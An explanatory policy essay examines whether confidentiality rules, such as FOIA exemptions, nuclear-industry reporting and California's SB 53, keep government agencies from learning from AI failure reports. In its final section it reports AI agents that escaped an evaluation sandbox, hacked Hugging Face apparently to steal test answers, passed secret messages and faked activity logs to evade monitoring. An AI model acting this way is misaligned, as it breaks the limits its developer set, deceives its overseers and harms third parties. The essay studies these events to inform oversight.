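# Whether confidential reports of government AI failures stop agencies learning from one another

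## What a failure report is, and how one agency learns from another

A failure report is a written account, held by a government body, of an AI or automated system that caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside human oversight. Governments hold a growing number of these reports, some from companies that must tell a regulator when a system goes wrong and others from agencies that run such systems themselves. The public can read only part of this material, and the reasons for withholding the rest are often legitimate. It is less clear whether this secrecy also keeps agencies from learning from one another, so that one repeats a mistake another has already recorded.

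Both secrecy and publicity can keep agencies from learning from a failure. A sealed report may never reach the people who could use it. But the person best placed to write a report is often the one it would embarrass, and if every report ends up in the newspapers, some people will stop writing them.

### Candour against openness

The argument for openness is partly about learning and partly about pressure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risk, cites two examples of pressure. US mines had fewer injuries once operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit exposed them. It's not obvious that the mine operators learned anything, though, because they presumably knew about their own injuries already. The filings made those injuries visible to other people.

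A well-documented case from Danish aviation supports the argument for candour. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information act forced the Civil Aviation Administration to reveal the contents of safety reports it had received. Airlines protested, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the administration's directors. Christensen also reports that accident investigators stopped giving the administration supplementary information. This bears most directly on learning between agencies, because publicity led one public body to withhold information from another.

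In 2001 Denmark's parliament made civil aviation reports confidential, made it illegal not to report, and barred prosecutions based on what people reported. Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent, according to the Danish paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because the three changes came together, it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from confidentiality. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more widely, with reporting rising when systems become confidential and falling steeply or stopping when contributors face exposure in court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians thought they would be more likely to report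 if lawyers could not obtain the reports. This is weaker evidence than the Danish counts because it records only what physicians said they would do.

The mining example and the Danish figures don't really conflict, because the first concerns the conduct of people who already knew about the problem and the second concerns how many reports arrive. Neither measures whether a second organisation did anything new. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. For example, a regulator that wants pilots to report their errors voluntarily can't easily fine them for those errors.

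### What counts as a failure

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, such as when a benefits system misreads income records and cuts off people who qualify. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as when a caseworker catches the error before anyone loses benefits.

In a *control incident*, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits set by its operator. This definition follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent, because the outsider instructed it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports a clear example in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

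An *oversight failure* occurs when the people or checks that should supervise a system do not. For example, an official who must approve each automated decision might approve hundreds an hour without opening the files. Short staffing can cause this as easily as carelessness can. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department thought the department could not sustain human review. The categories overlap. The benefits error above is an AI incident, and it is also an oversight failure if a reviewer approved it without checking.

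Attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, mostly fall outside this discussion. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes cases where AI is attacked from cases where its use or malfunction causes the harm.

Official definitions differ most on near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news articles, also includes near harm. The difference matters because a legal definition determines which incidents must be reported. Near misses also make up most reported incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and under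 1 per cent did major harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

Candour probably also matters most for near misses. A person who wrongly loses a benefit may complain, sue or call a reporter, so the harm may become known whatever the agency does. If a caseworker catches the error in time, only the caseworker and whoever made it may know it happened.

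### Three audiences and four kinds of secrecy

A failure report has three possible audiences outside the office that holds it: the public, other agencies, and overseers such as legislatures, auditors and inspectors general (the watchdogs inside government departments). Another agency mainly needs to know what broke and how to check its own system for the same fault, so it can often do without the names. An auditor asking whether officials followed the rules usually needs the names, as does a citizen seeking redress.

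People who write about incident reporting often treat these audiences as one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national arrangements, has a single criterion for formal ways of sharing incident information among institutions or notifying the public. A country could meet it with either a public register or a closed channel between ministries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an industry body of AI developers, more usefully distinguishes incident reporting, which runs one way from company to authority for oversight, from information sharing, which runs in many directions for learning. A report that has reached a regulator has therefore served oversight but not yet learning.

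A reporting scheme can give different audiences different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending details of how a company builds its models only to government, and accounts of harms and near misses to other developers and outside experts as well. Denmark did something similar with its aviation reports. After 2001 the public lost its right to see them, but airlines still received comparative analyses, airports received information on bird strikes, and anyone could read an anonymised annual report.

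Reporting failures to an overseer can do good even when other agencies learn nothing from the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Kesari (2023) that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by about 10 per cent, possibly because firms became more careful.

Four different things go by the name of secrecy, and they do not exclude the same people.

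A *public-records exemption* legally allows a government body to refuse to release a record to a member of the public. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) contains several. These exemptions do not apply when an official at another agency or a congressional committee asks for a report, because neither is making a public-records request.

A safety *privilege* is narrower and keeps statements and analysis from an accident investigation out of court and away from the public, so that witnesses speak freely. Investigators can still circulate the lesson if they write it up separately from the testimony.

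*Classification* limits information to people who hold a clearance and need it for their work, because officials judge that its release would harm national security. This shuts out other agencies, or most of their staff. The usual remedy is a tear line, a less sensitive version of the report for people who aren't cleared to read all of it.

Another case is *simple non-publication*, where no law forbids release but nobody has the job of passing the report on. Companies' serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act seem vulnerable to this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports go to different parts of the EU system and that no one has a mandate to consolidate them or share them publicly. Incident reporting in American cybersecurity is also scattered. Wei and Heim put the number of federal reporting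 requirements at 45 or more, across 22 agencies.

So a rule that keeps a report from one audience need not keep it from the others, and classification is the only one of the four designed to keep reports from other agencies. Some exemptions do rest on separate laws, such as those on trade secrets, that may restrict what officials can share with colleagues elsewhere, and an official who has promised confidentiality may interpret the promise broadly. Still, when a second agency has not seen a report, the exemption marked on it may not be the reason.

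### Five steps and a test

For one agency to learn from another's failure, someone has to detect the failure, record it and pass the record on, and the agency that receives the record has to read it and change its practice. Secrecy directly affects whether the record is passed on. It also indirectly affects what gets recorded, because staff may record less if they fear exposure and more if confidentiality removes that fear. The other steps can fail even when nothing is secret.

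The best figures on how often failure reporting goes wrong come from hospitals. For a 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded harms that reviewers had already identified among Medicare patients. The hospitals had missed 49 per cent, according to TechTarget, compared with 86 per cent in a 2012 review. Often staff had not thought of the event as harm, or had no standard practice of recording it. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after fewer still. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events to an outside body, and they reported 5.

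Fear may have played some part in this, but staff mostly cited narrow definitions and routine. The hospitals lost many of the lessons internally, before public release became an issue. The source of the reports also matters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting and judged each inadequate alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

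A fair test of whether secrecy did damage is whether the second agency would have acted differently had it seen the report. It would have done so only if it ran or planned a similar system, had the time and authority to change it, and did not already know about the fault from a supplier or the press. Direct proof is rare, so the next best evidence is what the agency did once the report became public, or how it had treated earlier warnings. If it had ignored a public warning, it would probably have ignored the confidential report too.

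The Danish reports may have helped reduce runway incursions, in which aircraft stray onto a runway without permission. They showed that incursions by private aircraft were concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and the administration passed its information to airport safety teams. Recorded incursions fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. It is uncertain how much the reports contributed, because the administration had also run a broad publicity campaign in 2002, and the number of incursions reported may not match the number that occurred.

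### A model with invented numbers

A small formula makes the trade-off between candour and openness easier to see:

lessons delivered = incidents × share reported × share of agencies reached × share of useful detail kept

The terms multiply because a loss at one stage carries through to the end. Mengesha and colleagues similarly describe the path into public AI incident databases as a funnel whose biases compound. Every number in the table is invented.

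| How reports travel | Incidents | Share reported | Share of agencies reached | Share of detail kept | Lessons delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 100 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Sealed reports | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| De-identified sharing | 100 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 42 |

A de-identified report leaves out names, organisations and other identifying details. In this example, 70 de-identified reports reach everyone, while publication delivers the equivalent of 30 full reports. The two are equal when de-identified reports keep 3/7 of their detail, or about 43 per cent, because 70 × 3/7 = 30. De-identified reports deliver more if they keep more detail than that, and publication delivers more if they keep less.

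That threshold could be a problem for AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reports about AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough cases. It acknowledges that this loses detail. If only two agencies use a supplier's product, naming the product nearly identifies the agency, but the product's name may be all that other agencies need to learn from the report.

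The result depends just as much on the other invented values. If publicity cut reporting only to half the sealed rate, as the Danish fall might suggest, publication would score 40 and almost match de-identified sharing. Sealed reports score badly because they reach only a tenth of agencies. A closed channel that carried them to 53 per cent of agencies would beat both alternatives without making the reports public.

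The formula also treats its terms as independent, which they probably aren't. Wei and Heim note that a lack of confidentiality can skew the kinds of incident people report as well as the number, so the 30 reports still filed when reports are published may not be the 30 most worth reading. The formula assumes 100 incidents whatever the rules, but if publicity makes operators more careful, as it seems to have done in the mines, there will be fewer failures to report, and the formula will count that improvement as a loss of lessons.

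## Public-records exemptions and the nuclear operators' reports

In the US, agencies usually rely on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to keep a failure report from the public. The law gives anyone the right to request a federal record and gives agencies nine grounds for refusing. Those grounds do not apply when one federal agency requests a record from another, but other laws and habits can still keep agencies from sharing a report.

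### Grounds for refusing a request

Five of the exemptions could plausibly cover a report on a failed AI system. Exemption 1 covers classified information. The U.S. Code requires officials to have classified the record properly, not just stamped it secret.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute makes secret. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding the records or set particular criteria for withholding them. A statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. Congress uses this exemption when it wants to protect a new kind of report.

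Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. If an agency bought its AI system, the supplier's settings, test results and error rates might all qualify.

Exemption 5 covers internal memos that an agency would not have to give a private opponent in a lawsuit. These include legal advice and "deliberative" material, such as a draft recommendation on whether to switch a system off. The military also uses this exemption to protect what witnesses tell its safety investigators. Courts generally require agencies to release facts that can be separated from the deliberation, so an account of what a chatbot told people is harder to withhold than an argument about what to do next.

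Exemption 7(E) covers law-enforcement techniques, and guidelines whose release could help people evade the law. In a case before a federal appeals court (Eighth Circuit, 2024), the tax agency invoked it to withhold part of its staff manual. A benefits agency might do the same for the rules its software uses to flag suspected fraud.

Barczewski (2024) explains in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the act's exemptions permit an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. Since 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law forbids disclosure. It must also release any parts of the record that it can separate from the exempt material. According to FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, an agency that has shown an exemption applies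 must still explain what particular harm would follow from release. The FBI failed to do this for records about its 2007 impersonation of an Associated Press editor, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

On paper, then, an agency cannot withhold a failure report just because it is embarrassing. But the harm test does not apply to material withheld under Exemption 3, so if a statute makes a whole class of reports secret, agencies do not have to justify withholding each one.

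### What limits sharing between agencies

Federal agencies cannot file FOIA requests, though individuals, companies, and state and local governments can, according to the National Archives' rule *Who can file a FOIA request?* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Exemption 5 protects "inter-agency" memos as well as internal ones, which implies that agencies write to one another.

The Justice Department's *The Effect of Prior Disclosure* (1983) says that only disclosure outside the executive branch can threaten a public-records exemption. Officials may worry that sharing a report will stop them from withholding it from the public, but under this rule they can share it with other executive agencies and keep the exemption. Even outside disclosure does not always end the exemption. The guidance describes a case in which the Navy gave an aircraft accident report to the aircraft's manufacturer, and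 a court still let the Navy withhold the report from someone else because the disclosure had served a government purpose. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably send a failure report to the supplier that has to fix the fault without losing the exemption.

The Justice Department's *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) gives the fullest statement of the law on sharing between agencies. The Federal Maritime Commission wanted to show confidential filings on shipping agreements to the State and Transportation departments, but the statute exempted the filings from FOIA and said they could not be "made public". The opinion concluded that this barred only public release. It presumed that federal agencies may share information freely, and held that Congress must leave no doubt if it wants to prevent them. It also noted that the Justice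 Department's own FOIA office did not generally read Exemption 3 statutes as barring transfers between agencies.

But Congress had copied the shipping provision from a law on company mergers, and the department's Antitrust Division interpreted the same words the opposite way, refusing to give merger filings to anyone outside the department. The 1985 opinion accepted that policy too, on the grounds that the President's control over information includes the power to restrict it. So one agency could lawfully share information while another with an identically worded statute withheld it. The presumption allows agencies to share but doesn't require them to, so a cautious agency can keep a report to itself even if no law requires secrecy.

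Several laws directly restrict transfers between agencies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of the official's job. The Justice Department's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) points out that agencies therefore have much less freedom to release commercial material than FOIA's permissive wording suggests.

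It is less clear whether the Act also covers disclosure to another agency. In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), the Justice Department considered whether a housing regulator could give other financial regulators data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the large mortgage companies. It concluded that the regulator could, because the regulator's own statute authorized the sharing. The department cited an appeals court that had seriously doubted whether the Act applied between agencies at all, but did not decide that question. It also assumed that the recipients would keep the data confidential. Under this opinion, such a transfer is probably lawful, but an official who misjudges the law could be committing a crime.

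The Privacy Act explicitly bars an agency from disclosing personal records to another agency unless an exception applies, such as the person's consent or a use the agency has announced in advance. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, not companies. Some statutes restrict particular kinds of information further. Tax law, for example, lists the agencies that may receive details from a tax return and how they may use them.

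A promise to a supplier can limit what an agency shares as much as a statute can. An agency that has promised only not to publish a report may still be free to show it to another agency, but if it has promised not to show the report to anyone else, it can't, or at least its lawyers will hesitate. Whoever drafts the promise may not be thinking about other agencies.

State agencies are worse off, because FOIA treats them as ordinary requesters. Yet they run much of the American benefits system, including unemployment insurance and Medicaid, so they may most need a federal report on a failed benefits tool. In the merger dispute, a federal appeals court held in 1985 that giving the filings to state attorneys general counted as public disclosure, even if the attorneys general promised confidentiality. The ruling concerned one statute, but a federal agency might reasonably fear the same result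 under another statute.

### The nuclear operators' reports

In 1992, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, which tested the use of secrecy to get candid reports. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators of American nuclear plants set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, collects accounts of things that went wrong, analyses them and sends the results to its members. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the understanding that the regulator would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

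In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for the reports. The NRC refused under Exemption 4. At the time, courts judged confidentiality by a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*. The agency had to show that disclosure would either impair its ability to obtain such information in future or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm.

The NRC relied on impairment, the legal form of the candour argument, but struggled to prove it. According to the Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), a trial judge accepted the argument, but an appeals panel sent the case back in 1987 for evidence of exactly how disclosure would reduce the quality of the reports. The trial judge ruled for the NRC again, and a second panel again found the proof insufficient.

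The full appeals court then voted seven to four to keep the old test for information that a business must supply and create an easier one for information it volunteers. Volunteered information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The majority reasoned that when the government can compel a submission, it is concerned with keeping the information reliable, but when a business volunteers information, the government is concerned with continuing to receive it. INPO had always restricted access to its reports, so the NRC could refuse the request.

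The campaigners objected that the NRC had the power to demand this kind of information, and that the new rule let an agency accept a voluntary report instead and so keep it from the public. The majority replied that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote for the four dissenters. She would have kept the *National Parks* test for voluntary submissions too, so that an agency still had to show harm. In her view, the majority had replaced an independent check by the courts with the supplier's disclosure habits, although courts are supposed to read FOIA's exemptions narrowly.

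Two panels had asked for proof that publicity would stop the plants from reporting, and found too little. The full court then ruled for secrecy under a test that, as the dissenters rightly said, no longer required such proof. Its ruling is therefore weak support for the claim. The claim may still be true, but the fall in Danish aviation reports after publicity is better evidence for it than anything in this case.

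The Supreme Court declined to hear *Critical Mass* in 1993, but in 2019 it went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops took in food-stamp payments. The Court dropped the requirement that disclosure cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the vote was 6–3, and Justice Ginsburg joined Justice Breyer's partial dissent, which would have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

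*Argus Leader* removed most of the practical difference between voluntary and compulsory reports. A company can now claim confidentiality even for a failure report it had to file, provided it has kept the contents private. The Court did not decide whether the government must also promise confidentiality, but a promise clearly helps, so suppliers have a reason to seek one. The case concerned a request made before the 2016 harm test took effect. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), another appeals court held that to withhold a report from newer requests, an agency must also foresee harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests, which restores some of the scrutiny that the Supreme Court removed.

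### Two tiers of reporting

The nuclear industry has both INPO's confidential analysis and public reporting. NRC rules require a plant to file a Licensee Event Report after certain events, such as an unplanned shutdown or the failure of a safety system, normally within 60 days. The plant must describe what happened, the cause, any staff errors, the consequences for safety and the steps it will take to prevent a repeat. It must also give the manufacturer and model number of each component that failed. The NRC publishes the reports, and anyone can search them.

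A de-identified report might have to leave out details like the model number. The nuclear rules require the model number, even though the report will name and embarrass the plant. This requirement is workable partly because filing is compulsory and a plant can't easily hide a reactor shutdown anyway. INPO's reports cover more candid material that a plant might leave out of a public filing, such as employees' views of their own managers' performance.

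Secrecy here weakened oversight of the regulator, but it did not stop plants from learning from one another. INPO's members and the NRC could read INPO's reports. The plant operators needed the reports most, and they received them because INPO wrote them for the operators' use. The court's decision did not change that. The campaigners could not see the reports, so they lost a way to check whether the regulator was acting on what it knew.

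AI suppliers and government agencies may not behave like nuclear operators. The United States has only a few dozen nuclear plant sites, one regulator supervises all of them, and an accident at one can shut down or bankrupt others. Each operator therefore has a selfish reason to help the others avoid mistakes, whereas a benefits agency has no such stake in whether another agency's chatbot fails.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

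INPO exists because a warning never reached the people who needed it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. The instruments showed a rising water level in one part of the system, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody was harmed, because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

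On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators again misread the water level and cut back the cooling. This time the reactor had been running at almost full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to find out why. It found that 13 months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written a memo warning that the Davis-Besse mistake could be very serious under other conditions and urging the company to give operators clear instructions. The company had issued none by the time of the accident, because colleagues in another department had asked whether the instructions might cause a different problem and nobody had settled the question.

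The NRC also knew about Davis-Besse. The commission found that the NRC collected an enormous amount of information about events at plants but had no systematic way to evaluate it for signs of a wider problem.

Secrecy explains little of this. The engineer's memo was a private company document, but no law stopped Babcock & Wilcox from warning its customers, and the plant had reported the event to the regulator. Somebody had detected the failure and written it down, but the manufacturer did not pass the warning on, and nobody at the NRC had the job of finding the plant's report in the files. If the operators at Three Mile Island had received the proposed instructions, they would probably have left the cooling on, so the case passes the test of whether a second organisation would have acted differently.

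The remedies fit this diagnosis. The NRC created an office to analyse event reports, and the industry created INPO to do the same for operators. Neither step required making more records public. INPO's reports were less public than the earlier filings, which had not prevented the accident, but someone was now responsible for reading and circulating them.

### Secret cyber-threat data that agencies must share

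The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about hostile activity on their networks and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. In return, the law limits their liability, protects their legal privileges and exempts the information they share from public disclosure under FOIA, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

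The Act also requires the government to share data received through its main automated channel with six departments and the Director of National Intelligence, even though the public cannot obtain it. Among other limits, these agencies generally may not use the data to bring enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

Most AI failures fall outside this arrangement. If a chatbot misstates the rules on benefits, no one has attacked it, so a report on the error would not normally count as cyber-threat data. A report on a flaw that let an outsider extract claimants' records from the same chatbot probably would.

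The protections are also precarious. They expired in September 2025. Congress later renewed them retroactively, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but a company deciding whether to share during a lapse could not have relied on the renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap now keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026. The industry groups want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A House bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act only to 19 March, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

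Data that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. But a promise of confidentiality that may expire within weeks is unlikely to persuade a nervous company to report.

### A worked example

Suppose a federal agency's chatbot incorrectly tells disabled people that they will lose their benefits if they take any paid work, and some of them turn down jobs. The agency investigates and finds that the chatbot was using an old manual that nobody had removed from its files. The table covers the resulting failure report.

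| Part of the report | What the agency could refuse a member of the public | What it could give another federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot got wrong, when, and how many people it affected | Probably nothing | All of it |
| Conversations with claimants | Names and personal details, under the privacy exemption (6) | A de-identified version, or the originals if a Privacy Act exception applies |
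| The supplier's settings and test results | Most of it, under Exemption 4, if the supplier keeps them private | Probably all of it for official use, subject to the Trade Secrets Act and any promise to the supplier |
| Legal advice and draft recommendations | Most of it, under Exemption 5, but not facts it can separate out | All of it, without losing the exemption |
| Fraud-screening rules that the chatbot revealed | Most of it, under Exemption 7(E) | All of it |
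| A security flaw the supplier reported under the 2015 Act | All of it, under Exemption 3 | All of it, for the uses the Act permits |

Exemption 1 would matter only if part of the report were classified, which is unlikely for a benefits chatbot.

Another agency with the same product could learn most of what it needs from the first row and the cause. Once it knew which product failed and that an outdated manual was to blame, it could check its own files and ask its chatbot a few questions whose answers have recently changed. None of this requires a claimant's name, and little of it is likely to be a trade secret. The supplier might object to the agency naming the product, but its objection would be weak if the contract were already public.

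If the conversations are stored on the supplier's computers, a requester might get none of them, even with the names removed. The Justice Department's guide to FOIA procedure says that a contractor's records generally count as agency records only if the agency controls them. It cites a 2023 ruling that the Interior Department did not have to obtain chat messages from the video service Zoom, because the department did not control them. Another agency might also get no conversations if the first agency never asked the supplier for copies.

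The first agency could warn every other federal benefits office on the day it found the old manual. FOIA would neither prevent nor require the warning. A state office using the same chatbot could request the report under FOIA, but only if it knew the report existed.

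## California's confidential reports on frontier AI

California was the first American state to make AI developers report dangerous failures to the government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), so a state agency holds reports that federal agencies, among others, might need.

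### What developers must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, with death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
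- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can cover a near miss. If an agent breaks out of its limits and harms nobody, its developer doesn't have to report it unless the agent also deceived the company in a way that suggests catastrophe has become more likely. The law probably doesn't cover most control incidents.

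The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

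Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may choose whether to review those from the public.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, which also includes proposals for California, the research group LawAI points out that developers only have to summarise the assessments they choose to conduct, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

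### One report's route through the state government

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write the company's software. On 3 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying activity records to evade the company's monitoring. The model has hurt nobody, but the company decides that the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so it must tell Cal OES by 18 March. California's Department of Technology is using a released version of the same model to update a benefits system, and would want to check its own records for similar falsifications.

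| Point in the process | Who else could learn of the incident | Does the law require anyone to tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury (not so here) | Police or another appropriate authority | Yes, within 24 hours |
| The developer reports to Cal OES | Nobody outside Cal OES | No |
| Cal OES reviews the report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | No |
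| Cal OES writes its annual summary | The legislature and the governor, and probably the public | Yes, but only in anonymised and aggregated form |

The department's best chance of seeing the report is for Cal OES to forward it. Under the law, Cal OES or the attorney general "may transmit" the report but do not have to. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not require them to consider the risks of withholding it. Officials can therefore comply with the law by withholding a report, but may be held responsible if they forward one that later leaks.

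The department could not get the report through an ordinary public records request, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act. As under federal Exemption 3, officials do not have to justify withholding each report.

The list of permitted recipients does not mention cities or counties, although counties run much of California's welfare system. LawAI reads the list as excluding other developers exposed to the same failure and only arguably including other states. LawAI also reads the law as giving no authority to share the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. A cautious lawyer might apply that rule to the hypothetical incident report too, because the model was in internal use when it falsified the records.

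The reports arrive in a sensible place, through a portal on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. The center routinely shares threat intelligence with state, federal, local and private partners, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Its staff presumably know how to turn a sensitive report into a usable warning, but SB 53 does not instruct them to do so.

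If Cal OES forwards nothing, the department must wait for the annual summary due on 1 January 2028, more than nine months after the report. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are few frontier developers, and they may report only one or two incidents a year, so very little might remain after these omissions. The department might read that a model had evaded its developer's monitoring without being able to tell that the department itself was using a version of that model.

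Some reports may never reach California. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with SB 53, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to the state.

### The breach at Hugging Face

About six months after the law took effect, a serious incident tested it. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company, so this was a control incident. Hugging Face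 counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to a Politico article that the committee's paper quotes.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

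The state's reading is defensible but open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against each category. The three that require actual harm clearly did not apply, which left deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

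When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that they had. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

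The remaining requirement is that the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. They also objected to the requirement itself, because a developer often can't tell whether an incident points to greater public danger until someone has investigated, and reporting is supposed to supply the information for that investigation.

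The law may also not have applied. LawAI notes that it cannot be determined from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

The public learned of the intrusion because the companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI then let outside investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

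### Whether secrecy or the definition did the damage

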